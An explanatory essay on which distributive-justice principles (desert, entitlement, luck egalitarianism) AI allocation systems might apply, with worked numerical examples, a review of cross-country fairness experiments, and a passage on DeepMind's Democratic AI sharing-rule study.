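# Effort, outcomes and unchosen disadvantage: what should AI allocation systems reward or compensate?

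## The rival principles and what each tells an allocator to do

Distributive justice is the branch of political philosophy concerned with how to divide goods and burdens among people who all have some claim to them. A story that goes back to Plato shows why this is hard. In the version told in *Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026), four children each have a claim to one flute. The first mended it and wants it as a reward. The second is the daughter of its last owner and considers it her birthright. The third is a flutist, so the flute would do the most good in her hands. The fourth has far fewer toys than the others.

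Nobody in the story is lying, and more facts would not settle who should get the flute. The adult holding it has to decide which kind of reason counts, and so does anyone who writes a program to rank patients for a donated kidney or applicants for a loan.

Market designers, the economists who write rules for matching people to goods, have built three of the four reasons into working systems. Some employers assign offices by seniority, which rewards past service. Kidney exchanges treat each patient as having a property right over her own donor's kidney. Universities favour applicants with high test scores because they are likely to do well on the course. The fourth child's reason has had less formal attention, but Ekici and colleagues point out that it is sometimes the only one available. Families waiting for public housing did not build the flats and do not own them, and it is hard to argue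 that one family would make better use of a flat than another.

### Circumstances, effort and two kinds of luck

Here, a claimant is any person, organisation or software agent with a stake in how something is divided. Circumstances are features that a claimant did not choose but that affect how she fares, such as family wealth or blood type. Effort is what she does and can be held responsible for, such as the hours she works or the share of her means that she contributes. The child who mended the flute appeals to effort. Two of the others appeal to circumstances but draw opposite conclusions from them. The owner's daughter thinks an accident of birth entitles her to the flute, while the child with few toys thinks she should be compensated for hers.

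In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck, and Knight (2013) quotes his definitions in *Luck Egalitarianism*. Option luck is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck covers risks that are not gambles in that sense. In an example from a Boston Review essay, a woman hit on a pedestrian crossing by a truck that runs a red light has bad brute luck, whereas a jaywalker hit by the same truck has bad option luck because jaywalking was a gamble.

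Insurance links brute luck and option luck. Going blind from a genetic condition is brute luck, but if the person could have bought suitable cover at a reasonable price and chose not to, her ending up poorer than others is at least partly option luck. Many real cases mix the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* describes a farmer who must choose between a field with a 75 per cent chance of losing the crop to frost and one with a 70 per cent chance of losing it to flood. She picks the first and loses the crop to frost. She chose an avoidable risk, but the other field would hardly have improved her prospects, so most of her loss is still brute luck. An allocator will misclassify her loss if it records only whether she chose the risk and not what her alternatives were.

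The last two terms separate outcomes that have already happened from those an allocator expects. The mended flute is a realised outcome because the first child has already produced it. The third child's music is a predicted outcome, which an allocator expects only if she gets the flute. In practice, allocators often use one number to measure both. An exam mark records what an applicant achieved, and an admissions office also uses it to predict how she will do. Only using the mark as a record of achievement rewards her. Giving her the place because of what she will probably do with it may be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

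### Strict equality and the two kinds of desert

Suppose there are three claimants. Ana works 4 hours with a tool that yields 3 units an hour. Ben works 8 hours with a tool that yields 1 unit an hour. Neither chose their tool. Cara cannot work, through no fault of her own. Ana makes 12 units and Ben makes 8, so there are 20 to divide.

Strict equality gives each of them 6.67. One argument for it is that nobody deserved more than anybody else before the work began. It is also easy to apply, because the allocator only has to count people and nobody has to prove anything about herself. But Ben would get the same third if he had worked one hour, or none. Vallentyne (2003), in *Brute Luck Equality and Desert*, rejects equality of outcome because it leaves no room for people to be accountable for their choices, whether or not they have the kind of free will that would make them accountable. Someone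 might still defend equal shares on other grounds, for instance that finding out who is responsible for what would cost too much or humiliate people.

Desert is the view that people should receive what they merit. A claim of desert requires a person, a thing she deserves and a ground for deserving it, as when a runner deserves the medal for being the fastest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists base desert on the value of what a person contributes and others on her level of effort.

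Desert by contribution gives Ana 12, Ben 8 and Cara nothing. Its appeal is that Ana and Ben made all the units, and that it gives both of them a reason to make more. But it also gives Ana 50% more than Ben for half the hours, entirely because of the tool she happened to have. Desert by effort stops the tools from affecting how Ana's share compares with Ben's. It divides the 20 units evenly over the 12 hours worked, or 1.67 units an hour, so Ana gets 6.67, Ben 13.33 and Cara nothing. However, it rewards eight hours spent badly as much as eight spent well, and an allocator can usually count units more easily than it can observe how hard someone tried.

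Vallentyne thinks that either ground can work if the allocator measures it against what each person was in a position to do. In his example, Able and Infirm each produce 70 per cent of the most they could have produced, so they may be equally deserving even though Infirm produces much less. If Ana and Ben could each have worked at most 8 hours, then Ben used all of his opportunity and Ana used half of hers. Cara had no opportunity to use, so her fraction is zero divided by zero, which has no answer, and the allocator has to find another basis for deciding her case.

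### Entitlement and the Chamberlain argument

Libertarian entitlement is the view that a holding is just if its holder acquired it justly, whatever pattern results across the group. In *Distributive Justice*, the central chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) holds that a person is entitled to a thing if and only if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it by a just transfer from somebody who was entitled to it. A third principle, rectification, covers what must happen after theft, fraud or enslavement.

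If Ana and Ben own their tools and what they make with them, Ana keeps 12 units, Ben keeps 8 and Cara gets nothing. Desert by contribution gives the same figures, but only by coincidence. On Nozick's view, Ana is entitled to her 12 units because she holds title to them, and she would be equally entitled to them if she had won them at cards. If Ana gives Cara 5 units out of kindness, the holdings become 7, 8 and 5. They no longer match what each person produced, but on Nozick's view they are exactly as just as the holdings before the gift. If it turns out that Ana stole her tool from Cara, Cara has a claim in rectification, even though the number of units each person produced is the same.

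Nozick calls a principle patterned if it makes shares vary with some natural feature of people, such as merit, need, usefulness or how hard they try. His best-known argument is against all such principles, and against strict equality too. He starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, which he calls D1. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to a home game. Over a season a million people come, each gladly paying the 25 cents, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has, in a new distribution, D2. Nozick asks how D2 could be unjust, since everyone was entitled to their money under D1, the fans chose to hand it over, and people who stayed at home still have all that they had before.

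The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* finds two problems for patterns in this story. First, if the starting point was just and so was each step away from it, a defender of the pattern has to explain how the result became unjust, and repeating that D2 fails the pattern doesn't explain this. Second, a pattern that gives people shares and then takes back the results of their spending seems to cancel what it gave. Keeping the pattern in place would mean either forbidding the transfers or repeatedly reversing them.

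The argument is strong against a rule that requires an authority to restore a distribution constantly, but weaker against one that adjusts shares occasionally. It also assumes that the transfer leaves third parties' positions unchanged. G. A. Cohen answered the argument in a 1977 paper that 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) lists among the main replies. He objected that a fan may be happy to pay 25 cents to watch a game without being happy for one man to hold $250,000 and the power over others that comes with it, and that people who never bought a ticket are also subject to that power.

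Entitlement theory is right that the history of a distribution matters, whatever one thinks of the Chamberlain example. If three people could have either 4, 22 and 13 units or 12, 10 and 9, an allocator that maximizes the total will prefer the first distribution, and one that seeks equality will prefer the second. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick, the person with 4 units is the slave of the person with 22, and the person with 13 is the overseer. An allocator that looks only at the amounts cannot detect this.

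But the theory is incomplete as an instruction to an allocator. Nozick says that he will not formulate the principles of acquisition, transfer and rectification, and that he knows of no thorough treatment of how to repair past injustice. A program would need those principles specified, along with a record of ownership reaching back further than most databases do. Much of what automated systems divide, such as places at a public university, also belongs to no claimant when the division begins. For those goods, the theory mostly leaves the decision to the owner, who may give them out on whatever terms she likes.

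### From the natural lottery to luck egalitarianism

Of the rules so far, only strict equality entitles Cara to anything. John Rawls did much to develop the idea that she has a claim, but that giving everyone equal shares is the wrong response to it.

Rawls (1968), in *Distributive Justice*, develops his own view by criticising two others. Under the first, natural liberty, the law opens every career to anyone with the talent for it and a free market determines what people receive. Rawls objects that people enter the market with whatever earlier luck and inequality have left them. The second view adds fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects whatever class they come from. This addresses the family people are born into but not the natural lottery, the chance distribution of abilities, whose result "is also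 arbitrary from a moral point of view". Rawls thinks that anyone troubled by the influence of either class or natural ability must, on reflection, be troubled by the other. He adds in passing that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate upbringing, which is a problem for any rule that rewards effort.

Rawls's own remedy is the difference principle, which allows the better-off to have higher expectations only if the arrangement that makes this possible also improves the expectations of the worst-off. Ana may keep her larger share if it leads her to produce more and some of the extra reaches Cara. Rawls also gives weight to a principle of redress, which says that society must somehow make up for undeserved inequalities, but he does not adopt it as the whole of justice.

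Rawls also limits the scope of his principles in a way that designers of allocation systems tend to overlook. The principles are for the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. They are "not meant for more limited associations", and he says that dividing a given set of goods among known individuals is a different problem. Ranking named patients for one kidney is a problem of that kind. There may be good reasons for the ranking to favour the worst-off, but Rawls's principles do not provide them.

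Luck egalitarians kept Rawls's worry about arbitrary luck but gave choice a larger role. They hold that inequality is unjust when it comes from brute luck and acceptable when it comes from responsible choice. Dworkin's formula, quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), is that shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Ana has no complaint if she has less than Ben because she preferred a free afternoon, but Ben does have one if he has less than Ana because of his tool. Cohen wrote in 1989 that "genuine choice excuses otherwise unacceptable inequalities", and Richard Arneson argued in the same year for equal opportunity for welfare. The main argument for the view is that it seems to explain two common reactions, that Cara should not suffer for what she could not help and that Ben should gain something from working a longer day.

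These three disagreed about what an allocator should equalise, as Knight recounts. Dworkin chose resources, in a wide sense that includes health and talent. He was worried about people like his character Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes and then needs extra income to be as content as his neighbours. Arneson kept welfare as the measure but asked only for equal opportunities for it, so Louis would not be compensated for tastes he chose to cultivate. Cohen thought that both resources and welfare count. His Tiny Tim cannot walk but is naturally cheerful and needs little to be happy, and Cohen held that he should have a wheelchair anyway. An allocator that follows luck egalitarianism must therefore first decide whether Cara has a claim to units, to wellbeing or to some mixture of the two.

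If it is to units, one luck egalitarian rule divides the 20 by hours worked and credits Cara with the average of the other two, which is 6 hours. That makes 18 hours in all, so Ana gets 4.44, Ben 8.89 and Cara 6.67. Tools no longer affect how Ana's share compares with Ben's, and Ben still gets twice as much for working twice the hours. Some readers will object that Ana, who worked, gets less than Cara, who didn't. The luck egalitarian answer is that Ana could have worked longer and Cara could not.

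The figure of 6 hours is a choice, however, and does not follow from the theory. Crediting Cara with 4 hours, like Ana, would give Ana, Ben and Cara 5, 10 and 5. Crediting her with 8, like Ben, would give them 4, 8 and 8. Dworkin developed a way to choose such figures alongside his imaginary auction of resources. He asked how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of the disability, and set compensation at that level. An economist could try to estimate this, but the answer would depend on how cautious people are assumed to be.

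Ana's hours may not reflect her choice in the relevant way if she stopped at four because she had a sick parent to look after. If nobody is truly responsible for anything, luck egalitarianism permits no inequality and gives each person 6.67, the same as strict equality. *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* treats this as a strength, because the principle tracks whatever responsibility people really have, while strict equality is right about responsibility only if they have none. That seems right as a comparison of the two principles, but it doesn't settle what a program should enter in the field marked "responsible". For that, the paper proposes that a committee of specialists make an educated guess.

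### When a voluntary gamble fails

Luck egalitarianism and desert by effort both reward Ben for his longer day, but they give different results if he loses a gamble. Suppose Ben could have taken a safe 8 units but stakes the day's work on an even chance of 16 or nothing, and gets nothing. Only Ana's 12 units remain. Under desert by effort, Ben's 8 hours still count, so he gets 8 of the 12 and Ana gets 4. Dworkin would say that equality gives Ben no claim to any of the 12, because he knowingly accepted the risk of losing for the chance to win. Cara still has her claim on the 12, because she did not gamble.

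Vallentyne has a neater case. Undeserving is lying on the beach when a fish worth 10 units washes up beside him. Deserving goes fishing, knowing that people occasionally catch nothing, and catches nothing. Suppose she chose wisely and deserves 10 units. Under pure desert theory, she gets the whole fish. The stronger form of luck egalitarianism requires people to share the benefits of brute luck equally. Each of them therefore gets 5 units, since the fish is pure brute luck and her empty net is option luck. A weaker form requires only that differences in brute luck have no effect on who ends up with what, which is compatible with the desert theorist's answer. Vallentyne complains that Dworkin and Cohen both shift between the two forms. The distinction matters for an allocation rule because only the weaker form allows Deserving to receive the whole fish.

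Desert theorists press the point hardest where the gamble was a good deed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who enters a burning house to save somebody and comes out with burns that need expensive treatment. She knew the danger and could have stayed outside, so on Dworkin's definition her injury is bad option luck and the resulting inequality is not unjust. Very few people believe that. If desert follows contribution, the explanation is easy, because she saved a life and the community owes her something for it. (What it owes need not equal what she lost, since the theory responds to the contribution.)

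Some luck egalitarians say that people should bear only the losses that follow from a choice that was at least partly wrong. Others accept that justice includes several principles, and appeal to another of them to justify paying for the rescuer's treatment. Either approach would get her treated, but the first requires the allocator to judge which risks were blameworthy, and many liberals do not want a state, let alone a scoring system, to do that. Luck egalitarians also disagree about ordinary gambles. Dworkin would leave the losses with those who gambled. Vallentyne holds that a society may pool the losses if it announces the scheme beforehand, and must do so where pooling improves everyone's initial prospects. Marc Fleurbaey would help a motorcyclist who crashed without a helmet, because he thinks nobody should end up very badly off. Critics who call luck egalitarianism harsh usually have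 people like that motorcyclist in mind.

The two camps also disagree about unchosen advantages. Ana got her good tool through brute luck, but her 12 units are a real contribution. Many desert theorists would therefore let her keep what she made with it, while luck egalitarians would not. Vallentyne sides with the luck egalitarians here because he doubts that any plausible account of desert can let unchosen advantages increase what a person deserves, so the disagreement is partly among desert theorists.

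Some of the conflict goes away if the allocator publishes its rule in advance. In Vallentyne's example, the conflict arises because nobody on the beach knew that a transfer was coming. If people have complete information about the results of their choices, including taxes and rewards, desert and strong luck egalitarianism can support the same allocation. Real claimants never have complete information. Rawls makes a related and more usable point that people who have done what a just system announced it would reward are entitled to the reward, and the community is obliged to provide it. This kind of desert depends on an existing rule, so it can't be used to choose which rule to adopt, but it does give an allocator a reason not to change its criteria after people have acted on them.

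### Four tests of a division

Economists have tests for judging a division without first choosing among these principles. One is Pareto efficiency, which means that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. All the divisions of the 20 units above pass, because any extra unit for one person has to come from another. Giving everyone 6 and throwing 2 away would fail, even though it is equal.

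The test is more useful once the total can change. Suppose Ana, expecting an equal split, decides not to work. Then there are only Ben's 8 units to divide, and each person gets 2.67. If promising Ana 9 units would persuade her to work her four hours, the other two could have 5.5 each, and all three would have more than twice as much as before. If Ana thinks the extra units are worth the hours, everyone gains, and Rawls's difference principle would allow the inequality. A strict egalitarian must either refuse the improvement or accept that something besides equality matters.

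A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another claimant's share to her own. With a single good that everyone wants more of, only equal shares are envy-free. Unequal shares can be envy-free if claimants compare packages of hours worked and units received. Desert by contribution still fails this test, because Ben would swap his 8 hours and 8 units for Ana's 4 hours and 12 units. Under desert by effort both earn the same hourly rate, and if each could have worked the other's hours, neither has reason to envy the other's package.

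No allocation of a single flute can pass the no-envy test, since three children will go home without it. A lottery gives them equal chances but does nothing for the losers after the draw. Ekici and colleagues count only some envy as a valid complaint. They consider cases where each person ranks all the objects and gets one. Suppose Bill has a room that he ranks second and Ann ranks fourth, and Ann has one she likes even less. Her complaint is valid because Bill got his second choice while she didn't get even her fourth. With a fixed order for breaking ties, there is always an allocation that leaves no valid complaint. But this kind of fairness towards the worse-placed has drawbacks even before effort is considered. Such an allocation can be Pareto inefficient, and no rule that always finds one can also guarantee that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

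Under the proportional share principle, each of *n* claimants should get at least 1/*n* of the total as she herself values it. For Ana, Ben and Cara, that minimum is 6.67. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one claimant in a large group has everything. It equals the average gap between two claimants' shares, taken over all ordered pairs (including each person's zero gap with herself), divided by twice the mean share.

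| Rule | What the allocator must know | Ana | Ben | Cara | Gini | Below the proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | How many claimants there are | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | Nobody |
| Desert by contribution | Units each produced | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | Cara |
| Desert by effort | Hours each worked | 6.67 | 13.33 | 0 | 0.44 | Cara |
| Libertarian entitlement | Who owned what, and every transfer since | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | Cara |
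| Luck egalitarianism, Cara credited with 6 hours | Hours worked, and why Cara worked none | 4.44 | 8.89 | 6.67 | 0.15 | Ana |

Rewarding effort produces the most unequal division in the table, slightly more unequal than rewarding output, because Ben gains a larger lead over Cara from his long day than Ana does from her good tool. The Gini coefficient doesn't distinguish inequality due to effort from inequality due to tools. It would be the same 0.40 if Cara had the 12 units and Ana had none.

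## What people accept when earnings come from work, talent or luck

Economists can find out which of these divisions people would choose by asking them to divide real money between strangers. Researchers recruit workers online for a short task, pair them off, and assign all of each pair's earnings to one worker. In some pairs the money goes to whoever did better at the task, and in others it goes to the winner of a lottery. A third person, the spectator, learns who got the money and why, and may move some of it to the other worker. The researchers then pay the workers according to her decision. The spectator gains and loses nothing either way, so her choice is evidence of what she thinks is fair.

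### One choice in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the paper in September 2026. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries took part through the 2018 Gallup World Poll. Each spectator saw one worker with $6 (adjusted for local prices) and another with nothing. The spectator could leave the shares unchanged, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or split the money equally.

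The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three treatments. In the luck treatment, a lottery had decided which worker got the money. In the merit treatment, the more productive worker had received it. The third treatment also used a lottery, but half of whatever the spectator took from the winner was lost, so an equal split left the workers with only $2 each.

The team measured how much inequality a spectator left in place by dividing the gap between the two workers' earnings by their sum. Leaving the $6 alone scores 1, the middle option 0.5 and an equal split 0. The team calls this a Gini coefficient, but for two people it is twice what the formula used for Ana, Ben and Cara would give, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

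Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper account of the working paper, reports a worldwide average of 0.366 under luck, 0.678 under merit and 0.417 when redistribution was costly. Merit therefore raised the average by 0.31, and cost raised it by 0.05. Earlier draft slides by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), which have the same title as the paper, put these effects at 0.26 and 0.05. By either estimate, the source of the inequality mattered at least five times as much as the cost of removing it, even though an equal split in the costly treatment destroyed a third of the money.

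The team distinguishes three views. Egalitarians think inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or performance, meritocrats object only to luck, and libertarians accept both. This libertarianism is thinner than Nozick's, since the spectator has no history of ownership to inspect. Each spectator made only one choice, which isn't enough to tell whether she is a meritocrat. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate the share of people holding each view by comparing groups, as they explain in *Attitudes to inequality*. The share who split equally even under merit counts as egalitarian, and the share who accept inequality under luck counts as libertarian. The meritocratic share is the share who accept inequality under merit minus the share who accept it under luck.

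Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50 per cent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 per cent egalitarians and just under 20 per cent libertarians. These figures can only be rough. If fewer than a fifth of spectators had accepted any inequality under luck, average inequality in that treatment could not have been above 0.2, but it was 0.366. Many spectators must have picked the middle option, which let the lottery winner keep $4.50, and none of the three categories fits them well.

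People in different countries disagree mostly about inequality that comes from luck. The newspaper reports that more than 60 per cent of people in northern Europe and North America are meritocrats, while more than 45 per cent in some African and Latin American countries are egalitarians. In China and parts of East Asia, 35 to 40 per cent accept inequality that comes from luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the journal article, reports wider acceptance, with majorities in China and India opposed to redistributing gains from chance. In the 2020 slides, Norwegian spectators left the least inequality when earnings came from luck and Chinese spectators left the most, and switching from luck to merit made less difference in India and China than anywhere else.

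Chinese spectators who let a lottery winner keep everything may not believe the winner should. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that many of them just didn't want to interfere. They ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France, in which half the spectators started from a split of 12 to 0 and half from 7 to 5. The Chinese students kept the starting split more often than the French in both cases, which a taste for inequality would not explain. Those who changed it distinguished merit from luck, and from the 12 to 0 start they gave the loser about as much as the French did. Students don't represent the whole population, but the result casts doubt on the estimated share of libertarians in China.

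People can accept an inequality without thinking it fair. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes an experiment in which adults in Shanghai and Norway could redistribute rewards between children. The more strongly adults felt that children should learn life is not always fair, the more willing they were to let one child have more.

### Talent, narrow wins and future managers

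"Merit" in these experiments means performance, which depends on both effort and ability. Most people don't seem to share Rawls's view that the distribution of ability is as arbitrary as the distribution of family wealth. In a large US survey, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues found that people accept inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after accounting for how much control they think a person has over each. NHH's *The Talent Paradox* (2026) bases their explanation on a further experiment. People seem to think that someone who has acted on her talent owns what it produced, even though she did not choose the talent. It made no difference whether the talent depended on a personal characteristic or an impersonal one. On that evidence, many Americans would probably let Ana keep what she made with her better tool, because she put it to use.

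People also reward winning more than the performance behind it. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) summarises experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, in which spectators left winners with about two-thirds of the money on average and about a third of spectators redistributed nothing. Spectators accepted more inequality when performance decided the contest than when luck did, even if the winner led by the smallest possible margin, and a bigger margin increased their acceptance only a little. A desert theorist would find this hard to defend, because two people who perform almost equally well deserve almost the same, whether desert depends on effort or contribution.

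The views of people in charge can also differ from the public average. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) asked 271 Cornell MBA students, most of whom wanted to become managers, whether to redistribute earnings that came from luck or merit, including when redistribution wasted money. The students left inequality of 0.43 under luck and 0.61 under merit, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 in pooled samples of the US public. When redistribution wasted money, the average inequality they left rose by 0.21, whereas cost has almost no effect on the public's choices.

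Under the usual classification, 23.2 per cent of the students were libertarians, 22.6 per cent were meritocrats and 9.9 per cent were egalitarians. The other 44.3 per cent fit none of these types. Across their three choices, many of these unclassified students gave the loser more under luck than under merit, but still let the lucky winner keep more than the loser. The students came from one business school, which is a narrow sample, but a company that tests an allocation rule only on its own managers may approve more inequality than the public would.

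### Luck that works through opportunity

Luck is easier to recognise in a lottery than in Ana's tool, because she still had to work for her 12 units. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, compared these two kinds of luck. They gave 2,400 online workers five minutes to encrypt as many three-letter words as they could, then paired them and gave $5 to the winner of each pair and nothing to the loser. Next, 1,170 people from a nationally representative US panel each made 12 decisions about real pairs. They could move any amount between the winner and the loser in steps of 50 cents, and the researchers carried out one of the 12 decisions.

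A third of the spectators judged pairs in which luck affected the outcome. With some probability a coin flip picked the winner, and otherwise the worker who encrypted more words won. These spectators knew the probability but not whether a coin flip had decided the contest. The rest judged pairs in which luck affected opportunity. Each worker got a random multiplier between 1 and 4, and the winner was the one with the higher score, calculated as words encrypted times the multiplier. A worker who encrypted 20 words with a multiplier of 1.2 scored 24, and lost to one who encrypted 10 words with a multiplier of 3 and scored 30. These spectators saw both multipliers but not how many words each worker had encrypted.

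The researchers compared coin flips and multipliers by the probability, *p*, that the better performer had lost. It runs from 0, where performance alone decided the result, to 0.5, where the result was pure chance. For coin flips, *p* is half the probability that the coin was flipped. For multipliers, the researchers counted how often the better worker lost across all possible pairings of their workers.

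Suppose a spectator thinks that the better performer should have 80 per cent of the money and the other worker 20. In the researchers' model, if she is unsure who performed better, her best compromise is to move a share of 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* to the loser, where *p* is the probability that the loser performed better. She moves 20 per cent if *p* is 0, 35 per cent if it is 0.25 and half if it is 0.5. It should make no difference to her whether a coin or a multiplier caused the uncertainty.

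Spectators moved more of the money when luck came through a coin (27.6 per cent on average) than when it came through multipliers (23.4 per cent). The two groups did not differ significantly where the better performer had certainly won, but where *p* was between 0.25 and 0.30, the coin group moved 34.5 per cent and the multiplier group only 22.8. Over the whole range, a rise of ten percentage points in *p* increased the transfer by 3.7 points in the coin group and 2.0 in the multiplier group. Even when the outcome was pure chance, the coin group moved only about 34 per cent on average and the multiplier group about 30, well short of an equal split.

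Much of the gap seems to come from miscalculation. Spectators reacted to the difference between the multipliers, so they treated 2 against 1 like 3 against 2. But the ratio decides contests, and *p* is 0.46 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Spectators also underestimated how much a small advantage matters when workers perform at similar levels. A lead of just 0.5 in the multiplier brings *p* to about 0.2.

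The researchers tested this by showing half the spectators the odds, such as a 77 per cent chance that the winner had completed more encryptions. Their response to a ten-point rise in *p* increased to 5.2 points for coins and 3.2 for multipliers, and the gap between the groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in ten of the twelve ranges of *p*. Since the multiplier group still responded less, some spectators may really believe that people should overcome a poor start. Expected changes in effort don't explain the gap, because spectators moved about as much as before (24.4 per cent) when workers learned their multipliers only after the task.

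Other experiments find that people correct only partly for unequal starts. In *They Never Had a Chance*, Dong, Huang and Lien (2022) studied workers who had received different training or job offers, and spectators corrected for only part of the difference. In *Difficult Merits*, Drucker (2025) gave some workers harder tasks, and a significant minority of participants compensated them. Preuss and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom in which luck determined who could work. Spectators tolerated more inequality there than when luck determined the payout directly. Cara is in much the same position as the people who couldn't work, and a luck egalitarian would probably treat her better than these spectators would.

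### Whether popular judgment can settle the rule

An allocation system based on these findings would reward performance, including performance that depends on talent, and would correct for luck only where it is as obvious as in a lottery.

She has a reasonable case. Philosophers have not agreed on a principle, she has no special authority to pick one, and other people will live under whatever she builds. Spectators' choices in experiments also match their politics. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, found that people in the United States and five European countries who act as egalitarians, meritocrats or libertarians in experiments differ widely in their support for taxes and transfers. A rule that people resent may also work badly. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, review evidence that workers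 who think pay gaps are unjustified put in less effort and quit more often. The 60-country results also count against an allocator that ignores the source of inequality, because people in most places care a lot about it.

What people accept may still be unjust, so the fact that Americans reward ability does not answer Rawls's objection. They apparently do so because they think a talented worker may keep the money she made. That reason is too narrow for the designer of an allocation system, because it does not apply to things the claimants did not make, such as donated kidneys and university places. Almost all the experiments here divide earnings, so they give little guidance about goods that nobody earned.

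In the multiplier experiment, spectators changed their choices once they knew the odds, so the average choice of uninformed spectators partly reflects a mistake about facts. A designer who copies that average builds the mistake into a system that could have calculated the odds. She also leaves out people's beliefs about what causes inequality. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide believe luck contributes more to inequality than merit does, so someone who accepts gaps due to merit may still object to most of the gaps around her.

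Allocation systems would do better to follow what people choose when they know how much a head start was worth, but this is hard to find out outside the laboratory. *Value in equality* (2025), a brief from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), attributes almost 30 per cent of market-income inequality in OECD countries to inherited circumstances such as gender, country of birth and parents' position. The national figures range from about 10 to 40 per cent, but they cannot be used to work out how much a particular applicant owes to her parents.

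Public opinion may also result from the arrangements it is supposed to justify. In the experiment, people from more unequal societies leave more inequality in place. Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the study, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that the researchers cannot tell whether the inequality or the acceptance of it comes first. If people come to accept inequality by living with it, an allocator that follows public opinion will tend to preserve existing inequality.

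Disagreement between countries makes the designer's choice harder. She could follow local opinion, which is easy to defend for a public service that one electorate pays for. But in a system that ranks people across borders, following local opinion would treat two claimants with the same record differently because of where they were born, which is a matter of brute luck. Averaging the countries' views would avoid this, but averaging egalitarian and libertarian views would produce a rule that neither group thinks is just.

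Popular judgment seems most useful for choices that a principle leaves open. Under luck egalitarianism, Cara has a claim, but the principle doesn't determine whether to credit her with 4, 6 or 8 hours. Spectators who understood how each figure would affect all three shares could reasonably choose one, or the people affected could vote. Neither method would show that luck egalitarianism is the right principle.

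## An AI-designed rule for sharing a fund among unequal players

The spectators in those experiments divided other people's money. In a study by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, players chose between rules that affected their own earnings. Groups of four played a game for real money under two sharing rules, then voted on which one they wanted to play under again. The researchers also trained an AI system to design a rule that would win such votes. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) compares the AI's rule with three others that closely resemble strict equality, libertarian entitlement and luck egalitarianism.

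### One fund and three ways to share it

In each round, four players receive coins, and each pays any number of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and the allocator divides all of it among the players. One player gets 10 coins a round. The other three all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8 coins, or 10 in the equal version. A random draw decides who gets the larger endowment, and endowments never change during the game, so they are brute luck, whereas players choose how much to pay in.

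Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The rich player pays in 5 coins and each poor player pays in both of hers. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. In the formulas below, *c* is what a player pays in, *C* is the total paid in, and *s* is *c* divided by the player's endowment. The sum of the four players' values of *s* is *S*, which here is 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5.

| Rule | Payout to a player | Rich player's payout | Each poor player's payout | Rich player's total after the round | Gini of the four totals |
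|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* ÷ 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 0.17 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × *c* | 8 | 3.2 | 13 | 0.33 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × *C* × *s* ÷ *S* | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.08 |

The strict egalitarian rule divides only the fund equally, so the rich player stays ahead by the 5 coins she kept. The libertarian rule gives each player what her own coins earned, and a rule based on desert by contribution would give the same payouts. The liberal egalitarian rule applies luck egalitarianism to the fund by paying each player according to the share of her endowment that she contributes. Of the three, only this rule uses information about endowments.

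### What each rule did to contributions

Under strict equality, a player who pays in a coin gets back 0.4 of a coin and the rest of the group gets 1.2, so she does best by keeping everything. Under the libertarian rule, she gets back 1.6 coins for each one she pays in, so she should pay in all her coins.

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the incentive to pay in depends on whether a player is rich or poor. In the example, a poor player who pays in 2 coins gets 5 back, while the rich player pays in 5 and gets 2.5 back. If the rich player paid in all 10, every player's *s* would be 1 and the fund of 25.6 would be split evenly. She would finish the round with 6.4 coins, compared with 10 if she had paid in nothing.

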